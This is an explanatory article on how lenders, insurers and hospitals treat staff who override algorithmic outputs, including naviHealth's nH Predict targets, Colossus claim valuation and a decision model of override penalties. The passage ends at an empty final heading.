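# Staff overrides of algorithmic decisions in insurance, credit and healthcare, and liability for penalising them

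## What is an override, and what counts as a penalty for one?

An override is a decision by a member of staff that departs from a model's output or the rule attached to that output. Lenders use models to score applicants, health insurers use them to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, and hospitals use them to flag patients who may be getting worse. Most of these organisations say that staff can disagree with the model. An underwriter can lend to someone with a low score, and a nurse can decide that an alert is a false alarm.

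An employer may discourage staff from using that power by disciplining those who depart from the model, rating staff on how often they agree with it, or making disagreement so laborious that few bother. This matters legally because lawmakers and regulators often treat human judgement as the safeguard against a bad automated decision. But employers can reply that staff who override an accurate model can easily make the decision worse, an argument that is strong in lending.

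### Score, rule and decision

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures and supervises US banks, defines an override in its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) as an approval or denial that goes against a system's recommendations or guidelines. The manual's text dates from 2007. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill by Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal that went to committee in October 2025, defines the term more narrowly for health care. Under the bill, to override is to make a decision contrary to the output of clinical decision support, software that informs decisions about a patient's care.

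The banking definition covers departures from guidelines as well as from a model's output. According to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), most credit scores do little more than rank applicants by risk. The bank then adds a cut-off, the score below which it will not lend. Managers choose the cut-off by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the cost of the extra bad loans, so two banks with the same model but different appetites for risk can reach opposite decisions about the same person. An underwriter who approves someone below the cut-off may think the score is wrong about this applicant, or she may accept that the applicant is risky but think the cut-off is too high.

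Insurers add rules to what an algorithm predicts. They turn a predicted length of stay into a target discharge date, and an estimate of an injury claim's value into a range within which the adjuster may settle.

Where a person can step in depends on how the organisation arranges the work. *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, describes several arrangements. Some banks let the score decide alone. Most large retail lenders automatically approve high scores and reject low ones, and send borderline cases to underwriters. Small banks tend to treat the score as one input among many, which makes it harder to say what counts as an override. Correcting a mistake in the applicant's file isn't an override, because the score changes but the usual rule still applies to it.

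Overrides also differ by reason. The FDIC calls an override informational when it rests on something the scoring process left out, and intuitional when it rests on judgement rather than the model. It also counts "policy overrides", where management sets special rules for certain types of application. An underwriter who applies such a rule is following instructions, so questions about penalties mostly concern the other two types.

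### A loan, a nursing-home stay and a sepsis alert

A low-side override is the approval of an applicant whose score fails the cut-off. For example, if a bank's cut-off is 650, an underwriter might approve an applicant who scores 640 because the applicant keeps large deposits at the bank, which the model does not count. A high-side override is the rejection of an applicant whose score passes, generally because the lender has learned something damaging. Who may override a score is largely a matter of bank policy. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) told banks to set clear guidelines on who could do so and in what circumstances, but the regulator withdrew that bulletin in April 2026 through *Model Risk Management* (2026), which sets no enforceable standards. *Model Management Best Practices*, from FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, prompts lenders to decide what level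 of authority an override needs. For example, a junior underwriter might propose an override and a senior one sign it.

An insurer may use a model to predict how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. During the stay, the insurer carries out utilisation review, a check on whether the care is medically necessary and therefore covered. A care coordinator, who is a nurse or therapist working for the insurer or its contractor, follows the patient's progress. Suppose the model predicts 17 days and the patient still cannot climb stairs on day 17. The coordinator can approve more days, but only a medical director, a physician who works for the insurer or its contractor, can deny them. The coordinator can therefore depart from the prediction on her own authority only in the patient's favour, so any pressure on her to match it is pressure not to approve more days.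 The patient's own doctors can object but cannot override the prediction, and the patient can appeal.

Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, obtained the records of one case. naviHealth, a contractor that managed nursing-home care for the patient's insurer, had predicted a stay of 16.6 days. Two days before the payment denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that estimate and asserted that the patient had recovered enough to no longer meet the coverage criteria of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.

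In a hospital, software might use a patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results to calculate a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the score is above a threshold set by the hospital, the ward nurse gets an alert and a protocol that calls for blood tests, fluids and antibiotics. Suppose the nurse finds that the patient has a fast pulse but feels fine, having just walked back from physiotherapy. She may be able to dismiss the alert herself, or the hospital may want a physician to agree. In any case, the antibiotics need an order from someone with authority to prescribe, either for this patient or in advance through a standing protocol. A physician can also override the software by treating a patient for sepsis when the score is low. The hospital's log of dismissed alerts will not include that override, because there was no alert to dismiss.

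### The override rate

Lenders have the clearest way of counting overrides. The FDIC calculates the override rate by dividing all overrides by all applicants. The high-side rate is the number of declined applicants above the cut-off divided by all applicants above it, and the low-side rate is the number of approved applicants below the cut-off divided by all applicants below it.

These figures summarise a sample tracking table in the OCC handbook. The approval rate falls from 89% to 15% at a score of 650, so 650 serves as the cut-off.

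| Score | Approved | Declined | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 or higher | 350 | 20 | 370 |
| 675–699 | 300 | 40 | 340 |
| 650–674 | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| 625–649 | 60 | 350 | 410 |
| Below 625 | 12 | 150 | 162 |

Above the cut-off there are 1,160 applicants, and the bank declined 110 of them:

High-side override rate = 110 / 1,160 = 9.5%

Below it there are 572 applicants, and the bank approved 72:

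Low-side override rate = 72 / 572 = 12.6%

Overall override rate = (110 + 72) / 1,732 = 10.5%

These numbers depend quite heavily on definitions. Suppose the bank sends everyone who scores between 625 and 674 to an underwriter. Some banks used to leave such borderline applicants out of the count, which here would cut the low-side rate to 12 out of 162, or 7.4%. The OCC objected to that practice in 1997 and recommended using the top of the band as the cut-off. Every approval below 675 would then be a low-side override, and the rate would be 472 out of 1,022, or 46%. The underwriters' decisions are the same in both cases, so anyone who judges staff by an override rate, or compares rates between banks, needs to know which definition is in use.

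Even a well-defined override rate is hard to interpret. A low rate may mean that the model is good, that staff are afraid to override it, or that they show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong. A high rate may mean that the model is poor or that staff show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a model's advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. FDIC examiners similarly treat both a high and an extremely low volume of exceptions to lending policy, a broader category that includes low-side overrides, as a possible warning sign.

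### Four kinds of penalty

**Discipline or dismissal.** The U.S. Senate bill's list of "adverse employment actions" is a useful reference whether or not the bill becomes law. It includes termination, suspension, demotion, retaliatory investigations, heavier work schedules, missed promotions, refused pay rises and bad performance reviews. It also includes losing access to telework or training, and losing admitting privileges (a doctor's permission to treat patients at a particular hospital). The bill would protect people who make coverage decisions for health plans as well as staff who care for patients directly.

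An **adherence target** is a performance goal for how closely an employee's decisions match a model's outputs, such as naviHealth's length-of-stay target. A bonus or a ranking is enough to back the target, without any threat, but the employer needs a record of who departed from the model and how often. According to the OCC, banks typically track overrides by the analyst who approved the credit, and they generally limit overrides in both directions. A bank examiner would expect to see a report of these overrides. The U.S. Senate bill, by contrast, would require hospitals and health plans to prohibit the sharing of override data on any identifiable professional, except for informing patients and for legal proceedings, so a hospital manager might not be allowed to circulate a similar report.

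Friction penalises overrides to the extent that disagreeing with the model takes more work than agreeing. Accepting the output may take one click, while rejecting it takes a written reason, a second signature and perhaps retraining for anyone who does it too often. Some of this friction is useful. FICO recommends that lenders give every override a reason code and avoid vague ones such as "miscellaneous". The OCC handbook treats overrides as a clue that the model may be missing something important, and that clue is lost if nobody writes the reason down. But a nurse with eight patients will feel ten minutes of paperwork as a burden, whatever its purpose. A hospital that asked for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those that followed the model, would learn more and discourage fewer overrides.

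Overriding a model can expose an employee to **greater personal blame**. If the result is bad, she has only her own judgement to point to, whereas if she had followed the model she could have pointed to the tool her employer bought and told her to use. Staff can understand this without a written policy. Employees can also be blamed for following the model. In *AB 2575* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on clinical software, the bill's author argues that health workers face pressure to defer to these systems, and added professional and legal blame when they follow a recommendation that fails. The committee's amended text accordingly barred retaliation (harm at work imposed because an employee did something the law protects) for relying on an output as well as for overriding one.

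Not every bad consequence of an override is a penalty for overriding. The amended California text applied only to retaliation "based solely on" the override or the reliance, and it did not change the worker's duty to meet the applicable standard of care. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse who dismissed a sepsis alert without looking at the patient. This distinction will often be hard to apply, since an employer who dislikes overrides can usually find some fault in how one was done.

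### A formal right and the incentives around it

In all three sectors, an organisation can cite a formal right to override as proof of human judgement while its incentives discourage staff from using that right. A naviHealth spokesperson made this kind of claim about human judgement, telling KFF Health News that the company's algorithm was not used to make coverage decisions and that its predictions "are estimates only". That may well describe accurately who signs the denial, but we can't tell from it how free the coordinator and the medical director were to disagree with the estimate. In the case that Ross and Herman documented, the medical director used the estimate as part of the argument for ending coverage.

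A recent California law leaves a version of the same gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a clinician's independent judgement when software informs care. On 30 September 2026 he vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians who exercised that judgement against the software. He objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would end up deciding clinical questions beyond that office's expertise, which is a fair point about enforcement. But as Azra Bihorac argues in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), leaving judgement with the clinician doesn't settle what happens when using it means resisting a system that the institution bought and wants everyone to use.

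An organisation with an accurate model should want few overrides, but overrides may also be rare because staff keep quiet to protect their jobs. The written policy and the override rate are not enough to tell which is the case. Better evidence would be what happened to the reviews and pay of staff who did override, and whether anyone checked if they had been right.

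## How have insurers tied staff to a model's figure?

The best-documented example is naviHealth, the contractor whose 16.6-day prediction a medical director used to argue that a patient's coverage should end. UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. In 2023, Ross and Herman obtained some of naviHealth's performance goals and interviewed former employees. UnitedHealth has since given its own account of the work in sworn court filings.

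An older example is Colossus, a program that car insurers use to put a price on injuries. There is less evidence about how insurers graded staff on it, but it raises another problem because each insurer adjusts the software and so can change the figure as well as hold staff to it.

### How nH Predict arrives at a discharge date

In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the government pays an insurer a set amount per member to cover their care, so the insurer keeps more of the money when nursing-home stays are short. Shorter stays can also be good for patients. One former care coordinator supported the use of nH Predict, naviHealth's prediction tool, because patients generally want to go home and are less likely to catch infections there. Nursing homes had also long profited from keeping people longer than necessary. Tom Scully, naviHealth's founder, recalled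 that many Medicare Advantage patients used to stay 20 days because Medicare's rules allowed it.

To run nH Predict, a coordinator enters the patient's main diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, then answers menu questions, such as how much trouble he has eating with a spoon and how much help he needs to get to the toilet. The software compares him with similar patients in a database of six million and estimates how long he will stay, how much therapy he will need and what help he may need afterwards. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it produced an estimate of 17 days in a few minutes.

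An estimate like this is based on when similar patients left, which isn't necessarily when they were ready to leave. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, pointed out to Ross and Herman that the length of a stay also depends on family support, the patient's home and whether the patient can afford to pay. Some patients in the database may have gone home early because their insurer stopped paying. If the database includes stays that naviHealth cut short, later predictions would be shorter too. The company declined to give details of what the database contains, and in 2023 it couldn't point to a peer-reviewed study of the predictions' accuracy.

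Several former employees nevertheless found the tool helpful for understanding a patient's likely needs. They objected to how managers used it after the takeover, when its estimate changed from a planning aid to a target date.

The staff who work with the estimate greatly outnumber the staff who can deny care. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a proposed class action brought by patients, about 1,500 care coordinators follow people already in nursing homes and use nH Predict to help choose the date of the next review. About 460 other clinicians review requests for admission, and about 122 medical directors decide the cases that these staff don't approve.

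UnitedHealth says that the coordinator sets the discharge date using her own clinical judgement, and that a medical director applies Medicare's criteria to any case she refers. Ross and Herman found that naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact day the algorithm projected. Both accounts may be true if managers expected coordinators to arrive at the algorithm's date.

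Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president, swore that the company does not use nH Predict to deny care. She also disclosed that, from 2019 until May 2023, the standard workflow was for staff to run an nH Predict report when they referred a request for nursing-home admission to a medical director. The timing suggests that the report had some bearing on the decision, though it doesn't prove that any director relied on it.

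### The 1% target

In 2022 naviHealth set care coordinators a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the days nH Predict projected. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. Ross and Herman found the new figure in a document listing one coordinator's performance goals for the year and in a presentation to a larger group of staff. naviHealth applies the target to the total days across many patients rather than to each stay. In the reporters' example, ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay a total of 101.

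Suppose a coordinator has 25 patients, each with a predicted stay of 16 days:

Predicted total = 25 × 16 = 400 days

Spare days at 3% = 12

Spare days at 1% = 4

If one patient needs five extra days, the total rises to 405 and the coordinator misses the 1% target, even if the extension is plainly justified and the other 24 patients leave on time. She can meet the target only if another patient leaves early. Under the 3% target, she could have approved two such extensions but not three.

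The 2023 goal also counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. These leave the coordinator more days for other patients. If one of the 25 patients goes back to hospital after six days, ten fewer than predicted, the coordinator has 14 spare days for the others instead of four.

| What happens to the 25 patients | Total days | Difference from 400 | Meets 3%? | Meets 1%? |
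|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leave on the predicted day | 400 | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| One stays five extra days | 405 | +1.25% | Yes | No |
| Three stay five extra days each | 415 | +3.75% | No | No |
| Two stay five extra days each, one returns to hospital ten days early | 400 | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| Three stay five extra days each, one returns to hospital ten days early | 405 | +1.25% | Yes | No |

It is unclear how much stricter the 2023 target was, because the 2022 document didn't mention short stays. If naviHealth left them out in 2022, the 24 patients who completed their stays would have had 384 predicted days and 11.5 spare days at 3%, compared with 14 spare days at 1% with the short stay counted. So the new target could be easier to meet than the old one in a month with enough short stays. Counting short stays also meant that a coordinator's numbers improved when a patient had to go back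 to hospital, which seems like a bad thing to reward.

Another problem is that nobody can predict recovery to within 1%. Suppose nH Predict is right on average, but individual stays vary independently around its predictions with a standard deviation of eight days (an illustrative figure). The total for 25 patients would then have a standard deviation of √25 × 8 = 40 days, or 10% of the 400 predicted. The coordinator would have roughly a 54% chance of finishing with 404 days or fewer, so she would miss the target almost half the time by chance, even if she approved no unnecessary days.

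With 10,000 patients, the same assumptions give a predicted total of 160,000 days, a standard deviation of 800 days and an allowance of 1,600 days. The chance of meeting the target rises to about 98%. A 1% target might therefore be a sensible way to check whether a whole company's stays are drifting from its predictions, but close to useless for judging one person's monthly caseload.

A naviHealth spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several metrics. The spokesperson said that if coordinators missed the target, supervisors would look more closely at the possible reasons, but would not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee by it alone. UnitedHealth added that medical directors made the denials, using Medicare's coverage criteria, and said it was false that naviHealth gave employees incentives to use a tool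 to deny care.

The reply doesn't dispute that the target existed. It is hard to reconcile with the document that listed the target among an individual coordinator's goals, and with former coordinators' accounts of supervisors preoccupied with their length-of-stay numbers. But those accounts come from a handful of people, most of them anonymous, and no court has ruled on them. The documents are good evidence that naviHealth set the target and tracked performance against it, but weaker evidence of how often supervisors punished staff for missing it.

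UnitedHealth has also argued in court that coordinators' performance metrics are irrelevant because coordinators can't deny coverage. But a target that makes coordinators reluctant to approve more days will send more cases to the medical directors, who can deny it. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota found the coordinators' documents directly relevant and ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on their evaluation, pay and discipline (*Order*, 2026). It refused the patients' request for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees.

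Those records may not prove much. A UnitedHealth personnel director swore that managers' notes are not part of an employee's file, and that the file generally gives no reason for a dismissal beyond a code such as "voluntary" or "involuntary". An employer that keeps records this way could punish people for departing from a model and leave little trace of it.

### Extensions, appeals and a dismissal

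The pressure began before the 1% target. In 2021, according to Ross and Herman, coordinators in at least two states noticed that medical directors were cutting off coverage for seriously ill patients whom the coordinators had marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare treats as skilled care. When coordinators complained about one director who kept overturning their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the director "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains directors to read all the documents in a case.

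Coordinators who repeatedly tried to extend stays had to explain themselves, and managers asked whether they needed retraining. Some of this may have been ordinary supervision, since UnitedHealth had taken on many more clinical staff after the purchase and wanted them to treat similar cases alike. If a nursing home thought it was unsafe for a patient to leave, a training document told coordinators to point out that nH Predict compared the patient with others of similar severity, and to ask why this one would be any different. That question is fair if the coordinator has time to listen to the answer and the authority to act on it. But one coordinator, who had 27 patients and as many as 40 in one recent week, said it was impossible to take in everything about them.

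Managers also monitored appeals, because a patient who appeals usually stays for several more days. At a 2023 meeting, a supervisor showed coordinators that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to patients' stays in the first several months of the year. naviHealth asked coordinators to find out why their patients were appealing. One coordinator refused to make the calls because she thought a patient would hear the question almost as a threat. The company said it wanted to find and fix unresolved problems.

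Another former coordinator said that a supervisor had told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the company could restart its review. She estimated that a new denial followed 99.9% of the time. She surely didn't mean that figure literally, but families described the same cycle of denial, successful appeal and new denial. naviHealth replied that there could be good reasons for repeated denials, for example if a wheelchair ramp that the patient was waiting for had been finished.

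Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist in Georgia, is the only former coordinator in the November 2023 investigation who gave her name. She said her supervisor told her to keep her variance below 3%, then below 1%, and told her that her patients appealed too often. One of her patients, a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery, couldn't manage the stairs at home when his predicted discharge date arrived. A manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down stairs on his bottom. The rehabilitation director said he could not climb stairs safely and that she would not have him do that.

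naviHealth dismissed Lynch in the spring of 2023. By her own account, the reasons were that she had missed performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and had missed deadlines for paperwork. The company had put her on a performance plan first and given her chances to improve. She blamed her caseload for the late paperwork, and said that meeting the numbers would have meant disregarding what patients needed.

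naviHealth could say that it dismissed her for poor performance overall, and it may well have done so even without the length-of-stay target. Nor was every extension she wanted clearly justified: she herself thought that Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay for the man who couldn't climb stairs. But if her account is accurate, the target was among the stated reasons for firing her, and a colleague who heard about it would have had good reason to ask for fewer extensions.

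An insurer can also control staff by limiting what they may approve. Until November 2023, naviHealth barred its admission reviewers from approving nursing care for certain groups, including most people who already lived in a nursing home and people whose dementia affected their ability to take part in therapy. Reviewers had to send these requests to a medical director because, the company said, the cases were complex and needed a physician's expertise. Staff said the directors nearly always refused the requests, which the company disputed. One employee said that when naviHealth lifted the restrictions, managers asked reviewers to log approvals for long-term nursing-home residents in a spreadsheet. A spokesperson said she was unaware of any such instruction. If it was given, reviewers could now approve these patients, but managers would have a record of each approval.

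### What the denial rates can tell us

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report, drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. Its main figures are for prior authorisation, the approval an insurer requires before care begins. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care (care in a nursing home, rehabilitation hospital or long-term hospital after an acute illness) in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for nursing homes alone rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, while its rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

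These changes are large, but they don't measure the effect of the length-of-stay target. A denial of prior authorisation keeps a patient out of a nursing home, while the target applied to patients already in one. UnitedHealthcare also told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make decisions about admission.

The timing is also uncertain. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations treated 2022 as naviHealth's first full year managing these requests for UnitedHealthcare, but UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth began working for its plans in July 2019. Both could be right if naviHealth took over the work in stages. UnitedHealthcare was also testing other software at the time. In early 2021, a model for sorting requests led reviewers to deny more of them, which the company attributed to evidence that people had missed the first time. If that is correct, some of the extra denials were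 corrections.

The subcommittee concluded only that insurers may be pressuring reviewers to follow predictive tools. It cited Ross and Herman's reporting for naviHealth's performance goals, so it did not independently confirm the 1% target. It found something similar in a CVS email, in which a manager discussed reducing "unnecessary" referrals to the company's doctors and implied that the doctors' denial rate would show whether this was working. If staff refer only doubtful cases, doctors should deny more of them. But this measure also makes the screening process look worse when a doctor approves care.

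More recent figures point to mistakes at the admission stage. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published by the US health department's inspector general in June 2026, examined requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers. naviHealth handled half of all requests for nursing-home admission and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

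That doesn't mean 97% of the denials were wrong. Across all 19 insurers, patients or their providers appealed only 18% of denials, and insurers reversed 95% of those. So out of every 100 denials, about 17 were reversed on appeal, one was upheld and 82 were never appealed. Patients with stronger cases are presumably more likely to appeal, and some may send in records that the first reviewer never saw. Still, if insurers reverse nearly every challenged denial, many of the unchallenged ones are probably wrong too.

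UnitedHealthcare's own denial rate for nursing-home admission was 12.9% in June 2024, according to a July 2026 letter to the company from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). The rate was slightly higher than in 2022, even though naviHealth had stopped running nH Predict reports on admission requests by June 2024. This suggests that the tool was not the main reason the rate stayed high. A critic quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans* objected that the inspector general's reports ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of post-acute care. Those variations give insurers a reason to check requests carefully, but they don't explain why insurers reverse so many of their own decisions.

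### Colossus and the price of an injury

In the 1990s, US insurers began to adopt Colossus, software that was meant to make valuations of pain and suffering more consistent in car injury claims. Pain and suffering can't be documented with receipts the way medical bills and lost wages can, so two adjusters can put very different values on the same broken wrist. With Colossus, an adjuster reads the medical records and codes the injuries, the treatment, any complications and any lasting impairment. The software converts the codes into a severity score, and the score into a range of dollar values for a settlement.

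The adjuster uses judgement in choosing the codes. If she codes a neck injury as a simple sprain when the records also describe pain spreading down the arm, the software will rate the claim as less severe. An adjuster who thinks a range is too low could raise it by coding the injury more generously, without appearing to override the software. A strict rule about staying within the range might therefore lead adjusters to act on their disagreement through the coding, where it is harder to see.

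The insurer also has to decide how many dollars a given severity is worth in each area. It does this by "tuning" Colossus, usually with a sample of claims it has already settled. The choice of sample can make a big difference. Suppose an insurer has ten past claims of similar severity. It settled eight for $10,000 each, and two went to trial and cost $40,000 each. The average is $16,000 if the insurer includes all ten, but $10,000, or 37.5% less, if it leaves out the trials. An insurer might have a respectable reason for leaving them out, for example that juries are erratic, but an adjuster who sees only the final range can't tell that it did so.

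The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, alleged in *Low Ball* (2012) that some insurers had exploited this kind of choice to underpay injury claims. Its co-author Mark Romano had worked with Colossus at Allstate, one of the largest US car insurers. His experience makes the account worth taking seriously, but it is still an allegation by a critic of the industry.

In October 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to settle a multistate regulatory examination of its use of Colossus. Regulators were concerned that it had tuned and supervised the software inconsistently. Allstate also agreed to tell claimants that it might use such software, to tune it by a more uniform method and to strengthen its oversight and auditing. The regulators did not find that Allstate had systematically underpaid claimants, so the settlement is better evidence of poor control over a model than of a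 scheme to underpay them.

Former adjusters and claimants' lawyers have alleged that some insurers also expected adjusters to settle within the Colossus range and judged their work by whether they did. These allegations are less specific than naviHealth's written target, and practices probably differed between insurers. Insurers normally limit how much an adjuster may offer without a supervisor's approval, whether or not they use software, partly to prevent fraud and favouritism. The limit is more worrying if each request to exceed it counts against the adjuster in her performance review, or if the supervisor has a target too.

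An insurer that holds adjusters to the range could face a bad-faith claim. US insurers must handle their policyholders' claims fairly, and in many states a policyholder can sue for damages beyond the value of the claim if the insurer knew it was acting unreasonably or recklessly ignored that it was. This protection mostly covers the insurer's own customers. A policyholder might sue over a low offer on her own uninsured-motorist cover, or because her insurer refused a reasonable settlement and left her to pay the part of a jury award above her policy limit. Someone she injured usually can't sue her insurer for bad faith, although many Colossus valuations concern such people.

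Using software isn't bad faith in itself, and a well-tuned program may be fairer than an adjuster's hunch. The insurer is in danger if there is evidence that its staff knew a claim was worth more and felt unable to say so. The Arizona Supreme Court considered something close to this in *Zilisch v. State Farm* (2000), although Colossus was not central to the case. There was evidence that State Farm had set arbitrary goals for claim payments and tied adjusters' salaries and promotions to meeting them. The court held that such evidence could support a finding of bad faith, even where the value of the claim was open to reasonable debate. A target for staying within a software range differs from a target for paying less, but the difference would be smaller if the insurer had tuned the software to produce low ranges.

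### What regulators expect of insurers' models

State regulators oversee most insurance in the US and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. In December 2023 the association adopted a model bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*, which states can issue to the companies they supervise. About half had done so by 2025. The bulletin states that existing laws on unfair trade and claims practices still apply when software makes or supports a decision, and sets out what regulators may ask to see, but it creates no new offence.

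Regulators expect each insurer to have a written programme for governing its AI systems, with senior managers accountable for it. They also expect the insurer to test its models for errors and unfair discrimination, check whether they become less accurate over time, and keep records of this work. The insurer remains responsible for models it buys from vendors. An insurer that uses a program like Colossus would therefore need to be able to explain how the program was tuned, which was the weak point in the Allstate case.

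The bulletin has little direct force over naviHealth's work, because federal law displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. For other insurance, the bulletin lets a company match its controls to the risk, based partly on how far humans are involved in the final decision. An insurer could argue for lighter controls by saying that an adjuster or physician always decides, so an examiner should ask for those employees' performance goals as well as the model's accuracy figures.

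## What does a penalty do to the decisions staff make?

When overriding an algorithm carries a penalty, an employee has to be more certain the algorithm is wrong before she overrides it. In a simple model of her decision, how much more certain depends on the size of the penalty and on what is at stake. Real employees also have options that this model leaves out, such as changing what they enter into the software.

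### How certain must an employee be?

Suppose a care coordinator's patient has reached the discharge date that an algorithm predicted. She thinks there is a probability p that the date is wrong and the patient needs more time. If she follows a wrong prediction, the patient goes home too early, which does harm H. If she overrides a correct one, the insurer pays K for days the patient didn't need. Any override, right or wrong, also brings her a penalty c, because it counts against her in a review or means an hour of paperwork.

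Expected cost of following = p × H

Expected cost of overriding = (1 − p) × K + c

Overriding is the better choice for her when it has the lower expected cost, which is when:

p > (K + c) / (H + K)

Suppose H is 100 and K is 20, so an early discharge is five times as bad as an unnecessary extension. With no penalty, the threshold is 20/120, or 17%, so she should extend the stay even if she thinks there is only a 20% chance that the prediction is wrong. A penalty c of 40 raises the threshold to 60/120, or 50%. Once c reaches 100, the threshold is 100%, and she follows the prediction even if she is certain it is wrong.

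For a patient whose p is 40%, following the prediction has an expected cost of 40, and overriding it has an expected cost of 12 before any penalty. A penalty of 40 raises the cost of overriding to 52, so she sends the patient home, and the expected harm is 28 higher than it needed to be. She still makes the overrides she is surest about. A manager who reviews them will find that a larger share were right than before and may think the penalty is working, but the review won't show the harm from the overrides she didn't make.

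In practice the penalty, c, may vary from day to day. Under naviHealth's target, a coordinator faced a small penalty for an extension while she had spare days and a large one once she had run out, so two patients with the same needs could get different decisions.

### Penalising harmful compliance as well

An employer could try to balance the incentives by adding a penalty, m, for following an output that turns out to be wrong. Overriding then pays when:

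p > (K + c) / (H + K + m)

With c at 40, m has to be 240 to bring the threshold back to 60/360, or 17%. m is six times c because she incurs c on every override, while m applies only when she follows an output that was wrong, which at the threshold is one case in six. If the employer detects only half of these harmful decisions, m has to be 480. Detection may well be worse, since an override is recorded straight away, while a patient sent home too early may fall a week later and go to a different hospital.

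This would also be an unpleasant system to work under. At the threshold, the coordinator expects to lose 40 of her own whichever option she chooses. Removing c would be simpler. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes among its principles for human oversight that overriding should carry no career penalty. It also lists one way to discourage rubber-stamping, which is to make staff document a reason when they agree with the output as well as when they disagree. In the model, paperwork that takes the same effort either way cancels out, so the threshold stays at 17%.

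So far the coordinator has weighed the patient's harm and the insurer's money as heavily as her own losses. Few people do that. If she gives harm to others a weight w, between 0 and 1, the threshold without m becomes:

p > (K + c/w) / (H + K)

| Penalty c | Threshold if she weighs harm to others in full | Threshold if she gives it half weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% |
| 20 | 33% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 83% |
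| 50 | 58% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | No overrides |

With no penalty, the weight she gives others doesn't affect her decision, because she discounts both mistakes equally. But if she gives others half weight, a penalty has twice the effect, and c = 50 is enough to end overrides. An employer that relies on its staff's conscience to outweigh a performance target is therefore assuming that they give others a lot of weight.

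The same reasoning can support a penalty. A coordinator who cares about patients but not about the insurer's costs would extend every stay with any chance of being too short. Her threshold would be c/H, so a penalty of about 17 would bring it to the right level. A penalty might also help if she tends to overestimate p. Whether she does depends on how accurate staff are when they override.

### Effort can be enough

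An employee may follow a model she distrusts simply because thinking the case through is hard work. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, modelled a person who can accept an AI's answer or work out her own. She accepts the AI's answer when:

Chance the AI is right ≥ chance she is right − (effort / stakes)

The stakes are the reward for a correct answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. If avoiding the effort of working out her own answer is worth 12 to a staff member and the stakes are 120, she will accept the AI's answer unless she is more than ten percentage points more likely than the AI to be right. She isn't being irrational or showing automation bias, since she may know exactly how accurate the AI is.

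They then tested whether a bonus for independent work could correct this. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, with an AI's suggestion and its confidence shown on screen. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they chose to solve the image themselves. The third also earned 3p, but could get a 6p bonus for solving images on which the AI had low confidence.

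| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 51% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every image | 13% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% |

Paying participants to work independently on any image made the results slightly worse. Some chose to "solve" an image and then gave the AI's answer anyway to collect the bonus. The targeted bonus did better, especially on images that people usually classify more accurately than the AI, where accuracy rose from 50% to 57%. But participants who could earn it finished fewer images and reported a heavier mental load. The overall differences in accuracy are small, and classifying images for small payments is very different from reviewing a loan. The result still suggests that an employer shouldn't respond to a penalty on overrides by offering a reward for them.

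### Being wrong on your own

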